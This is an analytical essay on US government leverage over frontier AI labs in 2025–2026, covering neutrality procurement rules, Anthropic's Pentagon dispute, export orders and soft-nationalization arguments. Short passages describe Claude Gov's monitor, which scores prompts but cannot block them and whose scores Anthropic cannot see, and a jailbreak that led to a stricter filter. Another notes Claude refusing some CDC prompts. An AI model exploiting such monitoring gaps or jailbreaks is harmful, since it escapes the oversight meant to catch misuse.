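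The order says it is not meant to regulate models sold to the public, but its examples come from public products, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings. It also gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological "dogma". Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) pointed out that this defines bias partly by the government's own position on a disputed subject.

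The White House budget office issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in December 2025, and GSA wrote its own contract clause in 2026. The requirements changed considerably over this period.

| | July 2025 order | December 2025 guidance | October 2026 GSA clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Truth-seeking and neutrality, with DEI as an example of a dogma | The same principles without the mention of DEI | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
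| Evidence | Instructions, specifications, test results or similar documents | Usage policy, model documentation, user guides and a way to report bad answers | The government may run its own tests |
| Penalty | Termination after a chance to fix the problem, with the vendor paying removal costs | Termination for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation | Suspension at any time, and removal costs capped at 25 percent of the order after termination for cause |

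Large labs already publish most of what the guidance requires. An agency can ask for more, such as details of the training steps that affect accuracy, the filters on a model's answers, and any changes the company made to satisfy a foreign government, but it should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for doing little about existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

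Companies won milder wording in GSA's AI clause, but officials kept a great deal of discretion. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that objected to the June draft, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final clause largely dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on ideological judgments. But Will also reported that the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. The June draft let agencies suspend a model only until the vendor fixed the problem, and the final clause removed that limit.

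The clause could also discourage labs from weakening their safeguards. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that reduces a model's safety guardrails or increases its bias. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

### Did the labs change their public models?

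A purchasing rule can affect everyone who uses a model if one version is cheaper for the lab than two. Suppose, for illustration, that a special version for agencies would cost $20 million a year to train, test and maintain, while giving that version to every customer would cost $5 million in lost sales. The lab would then change the public model, but it would keep two versions if the lost sales came to $50 million. Small changes are therefore the most likely to spread, because they lose the fewest sales. Labs can also give agencies a different system prompt, the model's standing instructions, without retraining anything.

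A technologist quoted by Allyn (2025) thought companies might have to adapt because hundreds of billions of dollars in future federal contracts could be at stake. The labs' current federal sales are far smaller. But labs give up little by staying politically neutral, since a company selling to both parties' voters has its own reasons to avoid taking sides.

Anthropic did change the public version of Claude. On November 13, 2025, a week before the budget office's guidance was due, it published a method for measuring political bias and described changes to Claude's system prompt. Anthropic instructed the model to avoid unsolicited political opinions, use neutral terms and present opposing views well, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating*.

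Anthropic tested models with pairs of requests, one from the left and one from the right, to see whether each model handled both equally well. The scores were 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 for Meta's Llama 4. Small differences in the scores mean little because Anthropic designed the test itself and used only single exchanges about American politics.

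Anthropic had been training Claude to be even-handed since early 2024, well before the order or David Sacks's public attacks on the company. *Fortune* corrected Roytburg's article on this point. In 2026 Anthropic was still describing the training as part of its preparation for elections. The timing does suggest a response to the order, or perhaps to Sacks's attacks, but political pressure probably affected when Anthropic publicized this work, and perhaps some of the instructions, more than whether it did the work.

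AI companies may also have influenced the government. The budget office's guidance, released four weeks later, gave "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as its example of a bias test, and Anthropic had just published that method. OpenAI had reported in October that GPT-5 showed less political bias than its earlier models. Labs that publish such results make it easier for officials to adopt a standard the labs can already meet.

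### Claude Gov and the public Claude

In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security customers, and said they refuse less often when working with classified material. Their usage policy is also looser, except for the two limits that Anthropic refused to drop.

The monitoring also differs, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov has a limited monitor that gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything or change the model's behavior, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Secrecy explains much of this, since an intelligence agency could hardly let a private company read its analysts' questions. But it means Anthropic has the least oversight of Claude in the uses where mistakes could be most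 serious.

A separate government version protects the public model from some demands. If the Pentagon wants fewer refusals, Anthropic can retrain Claude Gov and leave the public Claude as cautious as before. This offers less protection against demands from civilian agencies, which often use ordinary commercial models. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using one when Claude refused some of its prompts. The neutrality rules exempt national security systems, so they apply mainly to the kind of model that the public also uses.

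Anthropic's August 2025 agreement with GSA could have eased this problem by bringing Claude Gov to civilian agencies, but six months later the president ordered agencies to stop using the company's products.

A separate version for the government doesn't help when the government uses its legal powers instead of acting as a customer. The June export order, for example, led to a stricter filter on Fable 5 for every user. Having two versions can also invite further demands, because a lab that has built a more permissive model for one agency can't easily tell another that doing so is technically impossible.

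### What the labs study

Several joint research projects between the government and AI companies are public. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all supported a DARPA competition, announced in 2023, to build AI that finds and fixes software flaws. In 2024 OpenAI began working with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, on ways to test whether AI helps people do biological lab work. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements added military prototypes to this joint work.

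These projects show that the government takes part in the labs' research, but they don't show that it chose the subject. Anthropic, for example, says it built its filters for biological and chemical weapons to comply with its own scaling policy. It turned on the full set of safeguards in May 2025, and government testers later helped improve them. The nuclear safeguards depended more on the government's secrets, but Anthropic wanted that help.

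Cybersecurity is a more likely area of government influence. According to the California court, Anthropic committed substantial resources to securing critical software when it introduced its Mythos model, at no cost to its national security customers. The joint security research it promised after the June export order may have enlarged this program, but the program began two months before the order.

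The government has also tried to change the research agenda directly. In March 2025 NIST rewrote its agreement with members of its AI safety research consortium, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It removed references to AI safety and fairness and asked members to work on reducing ideological bias. It is unclear whether any lab moved researchers from safety or fairness to ideological bias as a result.

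Labs also drop safety research for their own reasons. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, after the team's two leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that safety had taken second place to new products, but he didn't blame the government.

To measure a shift in priorities, outsiders would need to know how many researchers and how much computing power each lab devotes to government projects, and how those amounts have changed over time. The labs' policy announcements don't include these figures. Google, for example, counts more than 300 papers on responsibility and safety but doesn't separate those connected to government work. The labs couldn't publish a full account of classified projects. A lab could therefore move some of its best safety researchers to military work without outsiders noticing for some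 time.

The government caused the best-documented interruption of joint work. After the president's February 2026 order, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's AI, and sent the company stop-work orders. The court's account doesn't describe the contracts, so it is unclear whether the pause included the work on nuclear safeguards. If it did, the government's attempt to punish Anthropic interrupted research meant to keep weapons knowledge from people who might misuse it.

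## What the government needs from the labs

The military relied heavily on Claude when President Trump banned it in February 2026, and took about seven months to stop using it. That reliance gave Anthropic limited power, because the company couldn't take back a model it had already delivered and competitors were willing to supply the military instead. Commercial demand and private money protected Anthropic better, but both depended partly on its unusually fast growth.

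### Removing Claude

Claude's best-known military use was in the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing intelligence and choosing targets. Developers had built multiple Maven prompts and workflows with Claude, according to ARY News' *Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*, which relayed Reuters' reporting.

The war in Iran began on February 28, the day after the ban. Capital Brief, citing the *Washington Post*'s sources, reported that Claude was still a key part of the campaign through Maven, which was using classified data to suggest and rank targets in real time. Maven combines many tools, so it's unclear how much of the targeting Claude did. *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a similar report from CBS News. Trump had given the department six months to phase Claude out, so this use didn't violate the ban,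 as the title might suggest it did.

Switching models takes time. A prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another, so programmers have to test their prompts and often rewrite them. The department and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before the military uses it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, and presumably do the same for competitors' models. In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, expected that even beginning the switch would take over a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

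Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that by early June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. A week later the department announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider", according to Roytburg. On September 10 Under Secretary Michael told reporters that Maven had switched months earlier and that the last classified work would move by the end of the month (Vincent).

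The department was late to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth's six months ran out on August 27, and the chief information officer's 180 days ended a few days later. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which relays the BBC, reports that the department had stopped by October 5 and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. But *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) reported that nobody had explained the delay.

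It's hard to tell whether the military lost anything by switching from Claude. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either, but he had led the effort to remove Claude. Another official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with Claude. But that official was mostly complaining about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, where users can't build agents or connect a model to their email, and Claude might have been just as frustrating there.

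### Why the military's reliance gave Anthropic little power

Anthropic had no way to switch off the copies of Claude already on military systems. It could have refused to help with the transition, but Trump had threatened it with criminal consequences for refusing. Amodei didn't want to refuse anyway. He said it was a priority that troops not be "deprived of important tools in the middle of major combat operations", according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Helping was probably right, but it also meant the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic without fear of suddenly losing Claude.

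Anthropic cited the military's reliance on Claude in court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the company pointed out that the department wanted to use Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it. The government could answer that removing Claude overnight would have been more dangerous than keeping it for those months, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion.

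Anthropic had more power over agencies that wanted a model they didn't have yet. It announced Mythos on April 7. By mid-April, according to news reports cited by the California court, NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were deploying the model, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services around the start of March, and the NSA is part of the Department of War, which had excluded the company. On April 17, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos.

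But being useful to one agency evidently doesn't protect a lab from another. The Pentagon's leaders didn't change their position after Commerce Secretary Lutnick suggested, around the start of September, that Anthropic had made up with the government after a minor quarrel. Michael replied that he was glad the company had settled its problems with other agencies, but that the military still had to be able to use Anthropic's software for every lawful purpose, according to a Chinese-language report by 杨, *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类*.

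### What a second supplier changes

The Pentagon's alternatives limit how much it will put up with from a lab. Suppose the best model is worth $300 million a year to the department, the second-best is worth $270 million, and switching costs $50 million. If the best lab were the only supplier, the department would be better off accepting almost any restriction that cost it less than $300 million a year. If the second lab will sell without restrictions, switching would cost the department only $80 million in the first year, so it should reject any restriction that costs more than that. Once both models are running on its networks, the switch itself might cost $5 million, which would lower the limit to $35 million.

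These numbers are invented, but the Pentagon has moved in this direction. It had arrangements with eight companies by May, and by September Maven's users had both ChatGPT and Grok. Michael's stated reason was that a sole supplier might fall behind its competitors and leave troops with an inferior model. That concern is unrelated to Anthropic's limits and would be sensible for any buyer.

Smaller companies benefited too. By April, generals and investors were calling small defense AI startups, according to *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026). A startup's model is unlikely to match a frontier model in general, but it could replace one for a narrow task such as sorting maintenance records.

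Having several suppliers helps the government even if most of them dislike its terms, because it needs only one to accept. If each of four labs has an 80 percent chance of refusing a contract term, and they decide independently, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one accepts. Real labs also watch each other, and a lab that sees a competitor sign knows that if it refuses, it will probably just lose the business.

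A lab can regain some power by building a model that is clearly better than the others, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But this advantage may last only until a competitor catches up, which in 2026 could happen within months.

### Could the labs refuse together?

If every frontier lab refused the same term, the Pentagon would have to compromise, use weaker models or try to compel a lab to supply it. But an agreement among competitors to refuse would probably conflict with antitrust law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had jointly refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their pay. A good cause isn't necessarily a defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because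 bidding would lead to unsafe buildings.

The labs could answer that they were asking for a limit on surveillance, not for more money. The Supreme Court has protected some political boycotts, such as Black residents' boycott of white merchants in a Mississippi county (*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware*, 1982). But those residents were customers demanding equal treatment, while the labs would be competing sellers agreeing on their terms of sale. It's uncertain how a court would rule, and the Justice Department and the FTC, which would decide whether to bring a case, are part of the government the labs would be refusing.

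The labs have safer options. Each can refuse on its own and publicly explain why, and they can jointly ask Congress to write the limits into law. Competitors can generally lobby together legally, but a lab facing a three-day deadline can't wait for Congress to act.

A joint refusal would also be hard to defend politically. Hegseth's complaint about a corporate "veto" was exaggerated when Anthropic refused alone, because the military could buy from someone else, but it would have some merit if all the labs refused together. Even people who agreed with the limits might not want a few companies to decide how an elected government can use its military. Congress might respond by giving officials stronger powers to compel the labs.

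### Staff and public support

Researchers can make it harder for a lab to accept a government demand by threatening to leave, especially when a competitor would hire them immediately. On March 13, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. They were backing a competitor in its dispute with the government, which their own employers wanted as a customer. But they signed in their personal capacities, so the brief didn't commit either company, and Google signed its classified agreement six weeks later.

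Pressure from employees seems to have had more effect at OpenAI. Scientific American reports that the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after Altman faced strong pressure from inside and outside the company. This is the best evidence from 2026 that employees can change a lab's terms with the military. Customers were complaining at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the change the staff caused.

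Anthropic's other supporters in the D.C. Circuit included 149 former judges, retired senior military officers, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. Such broad support makes it harder to dismiss the company as a partisan opponent of the president, but it didn't win Anthropic the case.

Outside experts also objected to the June export order. Two days after it was issued, dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability that had alarmed officials a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. One signer, Veracode cofounder Chris Wysopal, told Roytburg that the order took the models away from defenders as well as attackers. Commerce lifted the order about two weeks later. The letter may have helped, but Anthropic had also made commitments and changed its filter by then.

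### Investors and founder control

Anthropic's large business partners had good reasons to keep working with it. Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, according to ARY News. Amazon had invested about $8 billion and committed up to $25 billion more, and Roytburg reported that Anthropic accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter. Yet Amazon's call to officials led to the June shutdown, so even an investor with that much to lose may not take the company's side.

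The structure described in Anthropic's October prospectus would make it hard for unhappy shareholders to force the company to give in to the government. The Long-Term Benefit Trust will keep its power over most board seats, and a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Strategic business partners mostly hold nonvoting stock. Employees other than the founders will get stock with voting rights only on certain matters. Investors who thought a fight with the Pentagon was hurting the value of their shares could sell them, but they couldn't replace the board.

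The founders' share can't explain Anthropic's refusal in February, because the company won't issue it until just before the stock offering. The trust already existed, but there is no public evidence that investors tried to overrule management and failed.

This kind of control protects whatever the founders want, and they may not want to limit military use. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, yet both companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Concentrated power may even help officials, since they have fewer people to win over or attack. Nolan reported that the prospectus lists Amodei's reputation among its risk factors.

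Anthropic also can't sell shares to the public until another federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, lets its registration take effect. This is normal for a stock offering, but a delay could hurt a lab that urgently needed the money.

### Moving abroad

A frontier lab can't realistically leave the United States in the short run to escape government pressure. The lab would have to take its model weights with it, and weights are the part of a model that export law covers most clearly. Commerce could require a license for the transfer by sending the lab a letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. The lab would also need data centers abroad, and the chips for them may need American export licenses too.

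Changing the company's legal address would achieve little. If its existing shareholders owned at least 80 percent of a new foreign parent, US tax law would generally still treat it as an American company. Its American offices and customers would remain under US law, and foreign ownership would make it harder to get clearance for classified work. Researchers who didn't want to move could join a competitor.

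A European government might welcome a lab that relocated, since according to Roytburg, Europe has no real competitor to the leading American models. But the new host would have its own military and its own demands. Opening more offices and data centers abroad is more practical than relocating because it gives a lab somewhere to grow if conditions at home get worse, but it wouldn't have helped Anthropic meet a deadline three days away.

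### Could a smaller lab have refused?

Some of Anthropic's protections would also have been available to a smaller company, while others depended on its size and growth.

| Protection | Did it hold in 2026? | Would a smaller lab have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The military's need for the model | Only until competitors could replace it | Only if no other model could do the job |
| Courts | Against the contractor ban, but not against exclusion from Pentagon work | Yes, if it could afford to sue |
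| Commercial customers | Yes, though some contractors left | Only with unusually strong demand |
| Private investors | Yes | Doubtful during a dispute |
| Staff and public support | Partly, mainly at OpenAI | Perhaps, if enough people knew of it |
| Founder and trust control | Not clearly tested | Yes, if the founders set it up early |

Suppose a lab takes in $500 million a year, spends $1 billion and has $600 million in cash. It can last a little over 14 months before it needs more money. If a dispute with the government costs it 30 percent of its revenue, that falls to 11 months. Anthropic waited more than six months for a ruling from the D.C. Circuit, and then lost. During a similar wait, the smaller lab in this example would have to raise money from investors who knew it might lose too.

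Fast growth makes such a loss easier to survive. If the same lab's revenue tripled, as Anthropic's did in the three months after the ban, it could lose 30 percent of the new total and still cover its costs, as long as its spending didn't rise much. Anthropic was also able to raise $65 billion that spring because investors expected the growth to continue. A company with the same principles but flat sales might well have given in, or refused and then run out of money.

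The courts would have helped a small lab sooner than these figures suggest. Judge Lin blocked the broadest measures 17 days after Anthropic sued, and a small company with equally good evidence of retaliation might have won the same order. But no court suspended the exclusion from Pentagon work, so the company would still have had to survive that.

That would matter little to a small lab that sold mainly to consumers, because it would have almost no military business to lose. But the startups that began getting calls from generals in April depend on the Pentagon for growth, so they would find it very hard to refuse an any-lawful-use clause even if they shared all of Anthropic's objections.

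## The arguments for creeping state control and for lab independence

Some observers think the events of 2026 show officials gradually taking control of the labs. Others could argue from the same events that the labs still make their own decisions and cooperate mainly because they want to. No single writer makes either case in full. People separately dispute whether elected officials should prevail over a private company on matters of war.

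### The soft nationalization thesis

*Soft Nationalization* (2024), by Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis, sets out an early version of the first view. It uses the term to mean that the government steadily gains control of private labs through many separate measures rather than one takeover. Cheng and Katzke reason that American labs lead in AI, that advanced AI will affect military power, and that Washington treats technological superiority as a top priority. They conclude that the government will tighten its control as its security worries grow. The paper lists 13 groups of measures, from monitoring a lab's daily operations to restricting its customers and buying its shares.

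Cheng and Katzke were making a forecast, and they say they don't recommend any of the measures. They also don't claim that labs depend on federal money or give in to threats.

Cheng and Katzke's forecast has held up fairly well. In June 2026 the Commerce Department decided who could use Anthropic's newest models, which is close to the customer restrictions they listed. Trump also showed interest that month in partial government ownership of AI labs, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But Cheng and Katzke expected the government to avoid measures that would hold back American research. That is hard to reconcile with excluding a leading lab and taking its best models offline.

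The thesis is also hard to refute, because almost any new regulation can count as a step toward control. Not every step has increased government control. Trump revoked President Biden's reporting requirement for AI developers in 2025, and his own testing order rules out a licensing system.

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, goes further and says that soft nationalization "is already underway". In the three stages it describes, the government first gets to see what the labs are building, then makes some releases conditional on its approval, and finally brings labs into classified projects and military planning. The essay says the labs will probably stay privately owned but come to resemble defense contractors, with outright nationalization only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

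One reader of *Soft Nationalization* objected that the legal and financial obstacles to a full takeover would disappear if the government became worried enough about superintelligence. The reply was that ownership might add little if officials already controlled the uses they cared about. That seems right for weapons and hacking, but partial control might not be enough for a government that wanted to stop a lab's research altogether.

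### The case for creeping control

The argument that officials are gaining control through pressure needs four claims to be true:

1. The government can impose losses that a lab isn't willing to bear.
2. Labs believe it will carry out its threats.
3. Labs therefore adjust their plans before anyone threatens them.
4. As a result, their decisions come to follow officials' wishes.

In a March interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), Dean Ball, who drafted much of Trump's AI Action Plan, paraphrased the government's message to companies that refuse its terms as "we'll set out to destroy your company". He also thought the dispute was making it much harder for Anthropic to raise money. But Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, so it could bear the punishment up to that point.

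A supporter of the creeping-control view could reply that a judge blocked the broadest measures within a month, so nobody knows what the full punishment would have done. The June export order is better evidence, because it took away Anthropic's best product overnight and the company made concessions within three weeks. The government can evidently impose losses that a lab won't tolerate for long, but it did so through export law, not by withdrawing its business as a customer.

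The government has often done less than it threatened, so a lab might reasonably conclude that officials exaggerate. Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that Hegseth's announcement would have been "corporate murder" if carried out as written, but that the formal notice was narrow and wouldn't be too disruptive. Officials never used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and they lifted the export order after 18 days.

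But a lab may have reason to fear a threat even if the government is unlikely to carry it out in full. Suppose a lab sees a 5 percent chance of a $10 billion loss and a 50 percent chance of a milder punishment costing $1 billion. Its expected loss is $500 million from each, or $1 billion in total, so it would concede a lot to avoid the dispute. Officials can also act informally. Ball pointed to Anthropic's allegation that officials were calling its customers and urging them to leave, which is very hard to sue over.

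There is less evidence that labs adjust before anyone threatens them. *The Cairo Review* cites reports that several AI executives believe the government expects early access to their models. That belief would explain why labs cooperate so much with a formally voluntary system, but the executives may also be glad to cooperate. If a lab's silence is treated as proof of fear, only open defiance could count as evidence against the theory.

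Punishment also doesn't always silence its targets. Perkins Coie, one of the law firms Trump targeted in 2025, represented the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and four other groups in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which supported Anthropic in California. But Perkins Coie had already won its own case in a lower court, and a lab that has never been in such a fight may be more cautious.

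Supporters of the theory could answer that it can be tested. If labs accepted their contract terms out of fear, some should ask for stricter limits once the danger recedes, perhaps under another president or after a court overturns Anthropic's exclusion. If none do, they probably agreed with the terms or didn't care much about them. The test is imperfect, because a lab may come to believe in a policy it first accepted under pressure.

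An objection to the last step, from adjustment to control, is that a lab can't follow the administration's wishes when officials haven't agreed on any. In September, for example, the Commerce secretary and the Pentagon disagreed about Anthropic.

Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* called the June order a new form of state power, the ability to switch off a model that people are already using. This is the government's most effective tool, but it is crude, because officials can use it to stop a release and can't easily use it to tell researchers what to build next.

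Cheng and Katzke suggest that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control, mainly over uses that affect national security. This makes the gaps in its control less surprising, but it weakens the argument for creeping state control. A lab that obeys officials on who may use a hacking model but otherwise makes its own decisions looks more like a regulated company than a nationalized one.

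*Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is more pessimistic. Its author had hoped that labs would keep some bargaining power even if the government nationalized them, but thinks the two disputes of 2026 make this less likely, "at least under the current administration".

### The case for independence

Someone who thinks the labs remain independent can argue that federal contracts bring in little revenue, that Anthropic refused a demand and kept growing, that courts limit what officials can do, and that shared interests explain much of their cooperation with the government.

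The revenue figures are hard to dispute for Anthropic, which gets less than 1 percent of its revenue from government. But officials can also threaten a lab's commercial sales, and they have influence over its buildings and power supply. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, argues that the labs increasingly resemble heavy industry because they control land, buildings, grid capacity and gas turbines, physical assets of a kind that governments have long known how to redirect.

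Those who think the labs remain independent reply that oil companies and banks also need permits, and few people would say the government controls their decisions. Evidence of control would have to include officials using a permit to change what a lab does, and none of the documented disputes with the labs centered on a permit. This is a good reply to the claim that the state already controls the labs, but it is less reassuring about the future, because a lab that builds more data centers will need more permits.

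Anthropic's refusal is the best single piece of evidence for lab independence, but Anthropic is only one company and was growing exceptionally fast. A week before the ban, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, raised a different objection in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026). He argued that Anthropic's position couldn't constrain the government, which would get AI without Anthropic's limits from someone else. By September the Pentagon had largely done so.

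Rozenshtein is right about the military, but a company can be independent without having any power over what its customer does next. Anthropic kept its limits, which supports the claim about independence. Labs also did not always need exceptional growth to get some of what they wanted, since OpenAI negotiated some limits on domestic surveillance, though they were weaker than Anthropic's.

The courts have protected Anthropic less reliably than some people expected. Russ Roberts, who interviewed Ball, said he would be shocked if they didn't rule for the company. Judge Lin did rule for Anthropic, dismissing the government's case as an "empty invocation of national security". But the D.C. Circuit then upheld the exclusion under the other statute. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a law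 against malicious interference into "a potentially coercive mechanism for federal procurement".

Even so, the government no longer defends its ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which was potentially its most damaging measure. Legal procedure can also restrain officials even if they never lose a case. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, Hwang and Roland (2026) accepted that the Pentagon's power over suppliers "deserves serious respect" but argued that Congress had specified how to use it. Ball made the related point that officials who expect to end up in court have a reason to act as though the rules bind them.

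Lin's ruling may not help the next lab very much. Officials who learned from it could exclude the lab after doing a proper risk assessment, discussing milder measures and avoiding insults on social media. The lab would have more warning and a better chance to reply, but it would find retaliation harder to prove.

Much of the cooperation began before any known threat, which supports the claim about shared interests. OpenAI dropped its ban on military customers in January 2024 and agreed to government testing that August. xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, before the department had punished anyone for refusing them.

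Labs would presumably want fewer state laws, better security testing and faster permits even if the Pentagon bought nothing from them, so the prospect of government business probably didn't create these shared interests. If it did, that would also count as leverage.

### Should elected officials have the last word?

Who should decide is a separate question from who has more power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the Pentagon in court, makes the clearest argument for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he wrote that the terms of war should come from "those most accountable to the American people" and not from companies seeking profit.

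Thayer accepts that courts may review national security claims, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping a "private veto" over lawful operations. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* likewise argues that "operational control can’t rest with a private permission structure". The think tank believes a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

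The main difficulty for Thayer's argument is that elected governments had agreed to Anthropic's limits. According to Ball, the Biden administration accepted them in 2024, and Trump's Pentagon renewed them in 2025. Thayer could answer that a government must be free to change its mind, especially in wartime. That is true, but a government can do so by ending the contract and buying from another company. Thayer's principle doesn't explain why it should also be able to punish Anthropic.

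Rozenshtein shares some of Thayer's view, though he criticizes the Pentagon. He wouldn't want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then decide which missions it could fly. He also asks readers to imagine a different president in 2029 who wants to drop xAI because it refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. A rule that forced the government to keep buying from Anthropic could also force that president to keep buying Grok.

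But Rozenshtein objects to a defense secretary and a chief executive settling the rules between them, since either person's successor can undo the result. Congress could decide which AI systems the military may buy and how it may use them. ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026) summarizes a similar warning from Daniel Castro that threats against Anthropic would mean the dispute was no longer a contract negotiation. CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* criticized leaving the terms to "some men in a room." Four senior senators had asked the two sides to keep talking, but their letter arrived when the negotiations were about to end.

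Ball also concedes that the government has a point about companies making public policy through contracts. He thinks that if the two limits mattered so much, Anthropic should have refused in 2024 to sell anything until Congress wrote them into law. Refusing would have been more consistent, but a competitor might well have supplied the military without the limits while Congress did nothing.

Congress's slowness is a serious problem for everyone who wants it to set the rules for military AI. The military is already using AI, so someone has to choose the rules until Congress acts, and Thayer can fairly argue that officials whom voters can hold responsible should do it.

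Legislation might not make the labs more independent either. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could specify what companies must, or must not, build into AI they sell to the government. A law could therefore force a lab to remove safeguards it had kept in a negotiation. The advantage of a law is that Congress would have to debate it publicly and it would apply to every lab, including those on good terms with the president.

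Ben Thompson's *Anthropic and Alignment*, on his site Stratechery, argues from power rather than accountability. It says international law matters little beside states' ability to "project force and coerce others", and then turns to the dispute with Anthropic. This may help explain why a government would refuse to let a company limit its military, but it doesn't show that the government should prevail. Domestic law also differs from international law, because American courts can and do stop American officials. Ball draws nearly the opposite lesson from the state's power. He worries more about the government than about companies because the government has a monopoly on legitimate violence.

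### One open conflict and a great deal of silence

Both empirical cases depend heavily on one company under one administration. The Pentagon dispute is the only open conflict in which a frontier lab is known to have refused a military contract term and suffered for it. The June shutdown was a separate episode but also involved Anthropic. Even Ball couldn't tell at the time whether the order targeted the company or reflected extreme caution about security, according to a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude*.

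Labs and the government usually negotiate in private, and outsiders know so much about Anthropic's negotiations mainly because it sued. The public record would understate the government's control if another lab quietly gave in to a threat, and overstate it if a lab quietly refused and officials let the matter drop. Nobody outside the negotiations can say which happens more often.

A company's silence about a competitor's punishment is just as hard to interpret, because the company may approve of the punishment, fear the same treatment or be happy to win the competitor's customers.

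The evidence also differs a lot between the four kinds of decision:

| Decision | Government's strongest lever | Observed effect | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Excluding a lab from military work | Anthropic kept two limits, while OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted broad terms | The other labs wanted the work and had weaker objections |
| Model release | Export orders | Anthropic took two models offline, and OpenAI later delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI may have followed the voluntary testing order without fearing a shutdown |
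| Safety policy | Conditions for lifting an export order | Anthropic put a stricter filter on Fable 5 | Anthropic might have blocked the jailbreak anyway |
| Research priorities | Funding and access to classified knowledge | Labs joined security research and built military prototypes | Labs wanted the research or the revenue, and nobody outside knows what they gave up |

The argument for creeping state control is strongest on model release. Shared interests can't explain the June shutdown, because Anthropic had refused to withdraw the models until it received an order. OpenAI's delay is weaker evidence of state control.

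The case for lab independence is stronger on permitted uses. Anthropic didn't drop its limits after being excluded. The exclusion can't have caused xAI's agreement, which came earlier, though it may have influenced Google.

The filter on Fable 5 made only one product more cautious, and there is no public evidence that officials dictated Anthropic's wider safety policy. Neither side has much evidence about research priorities.
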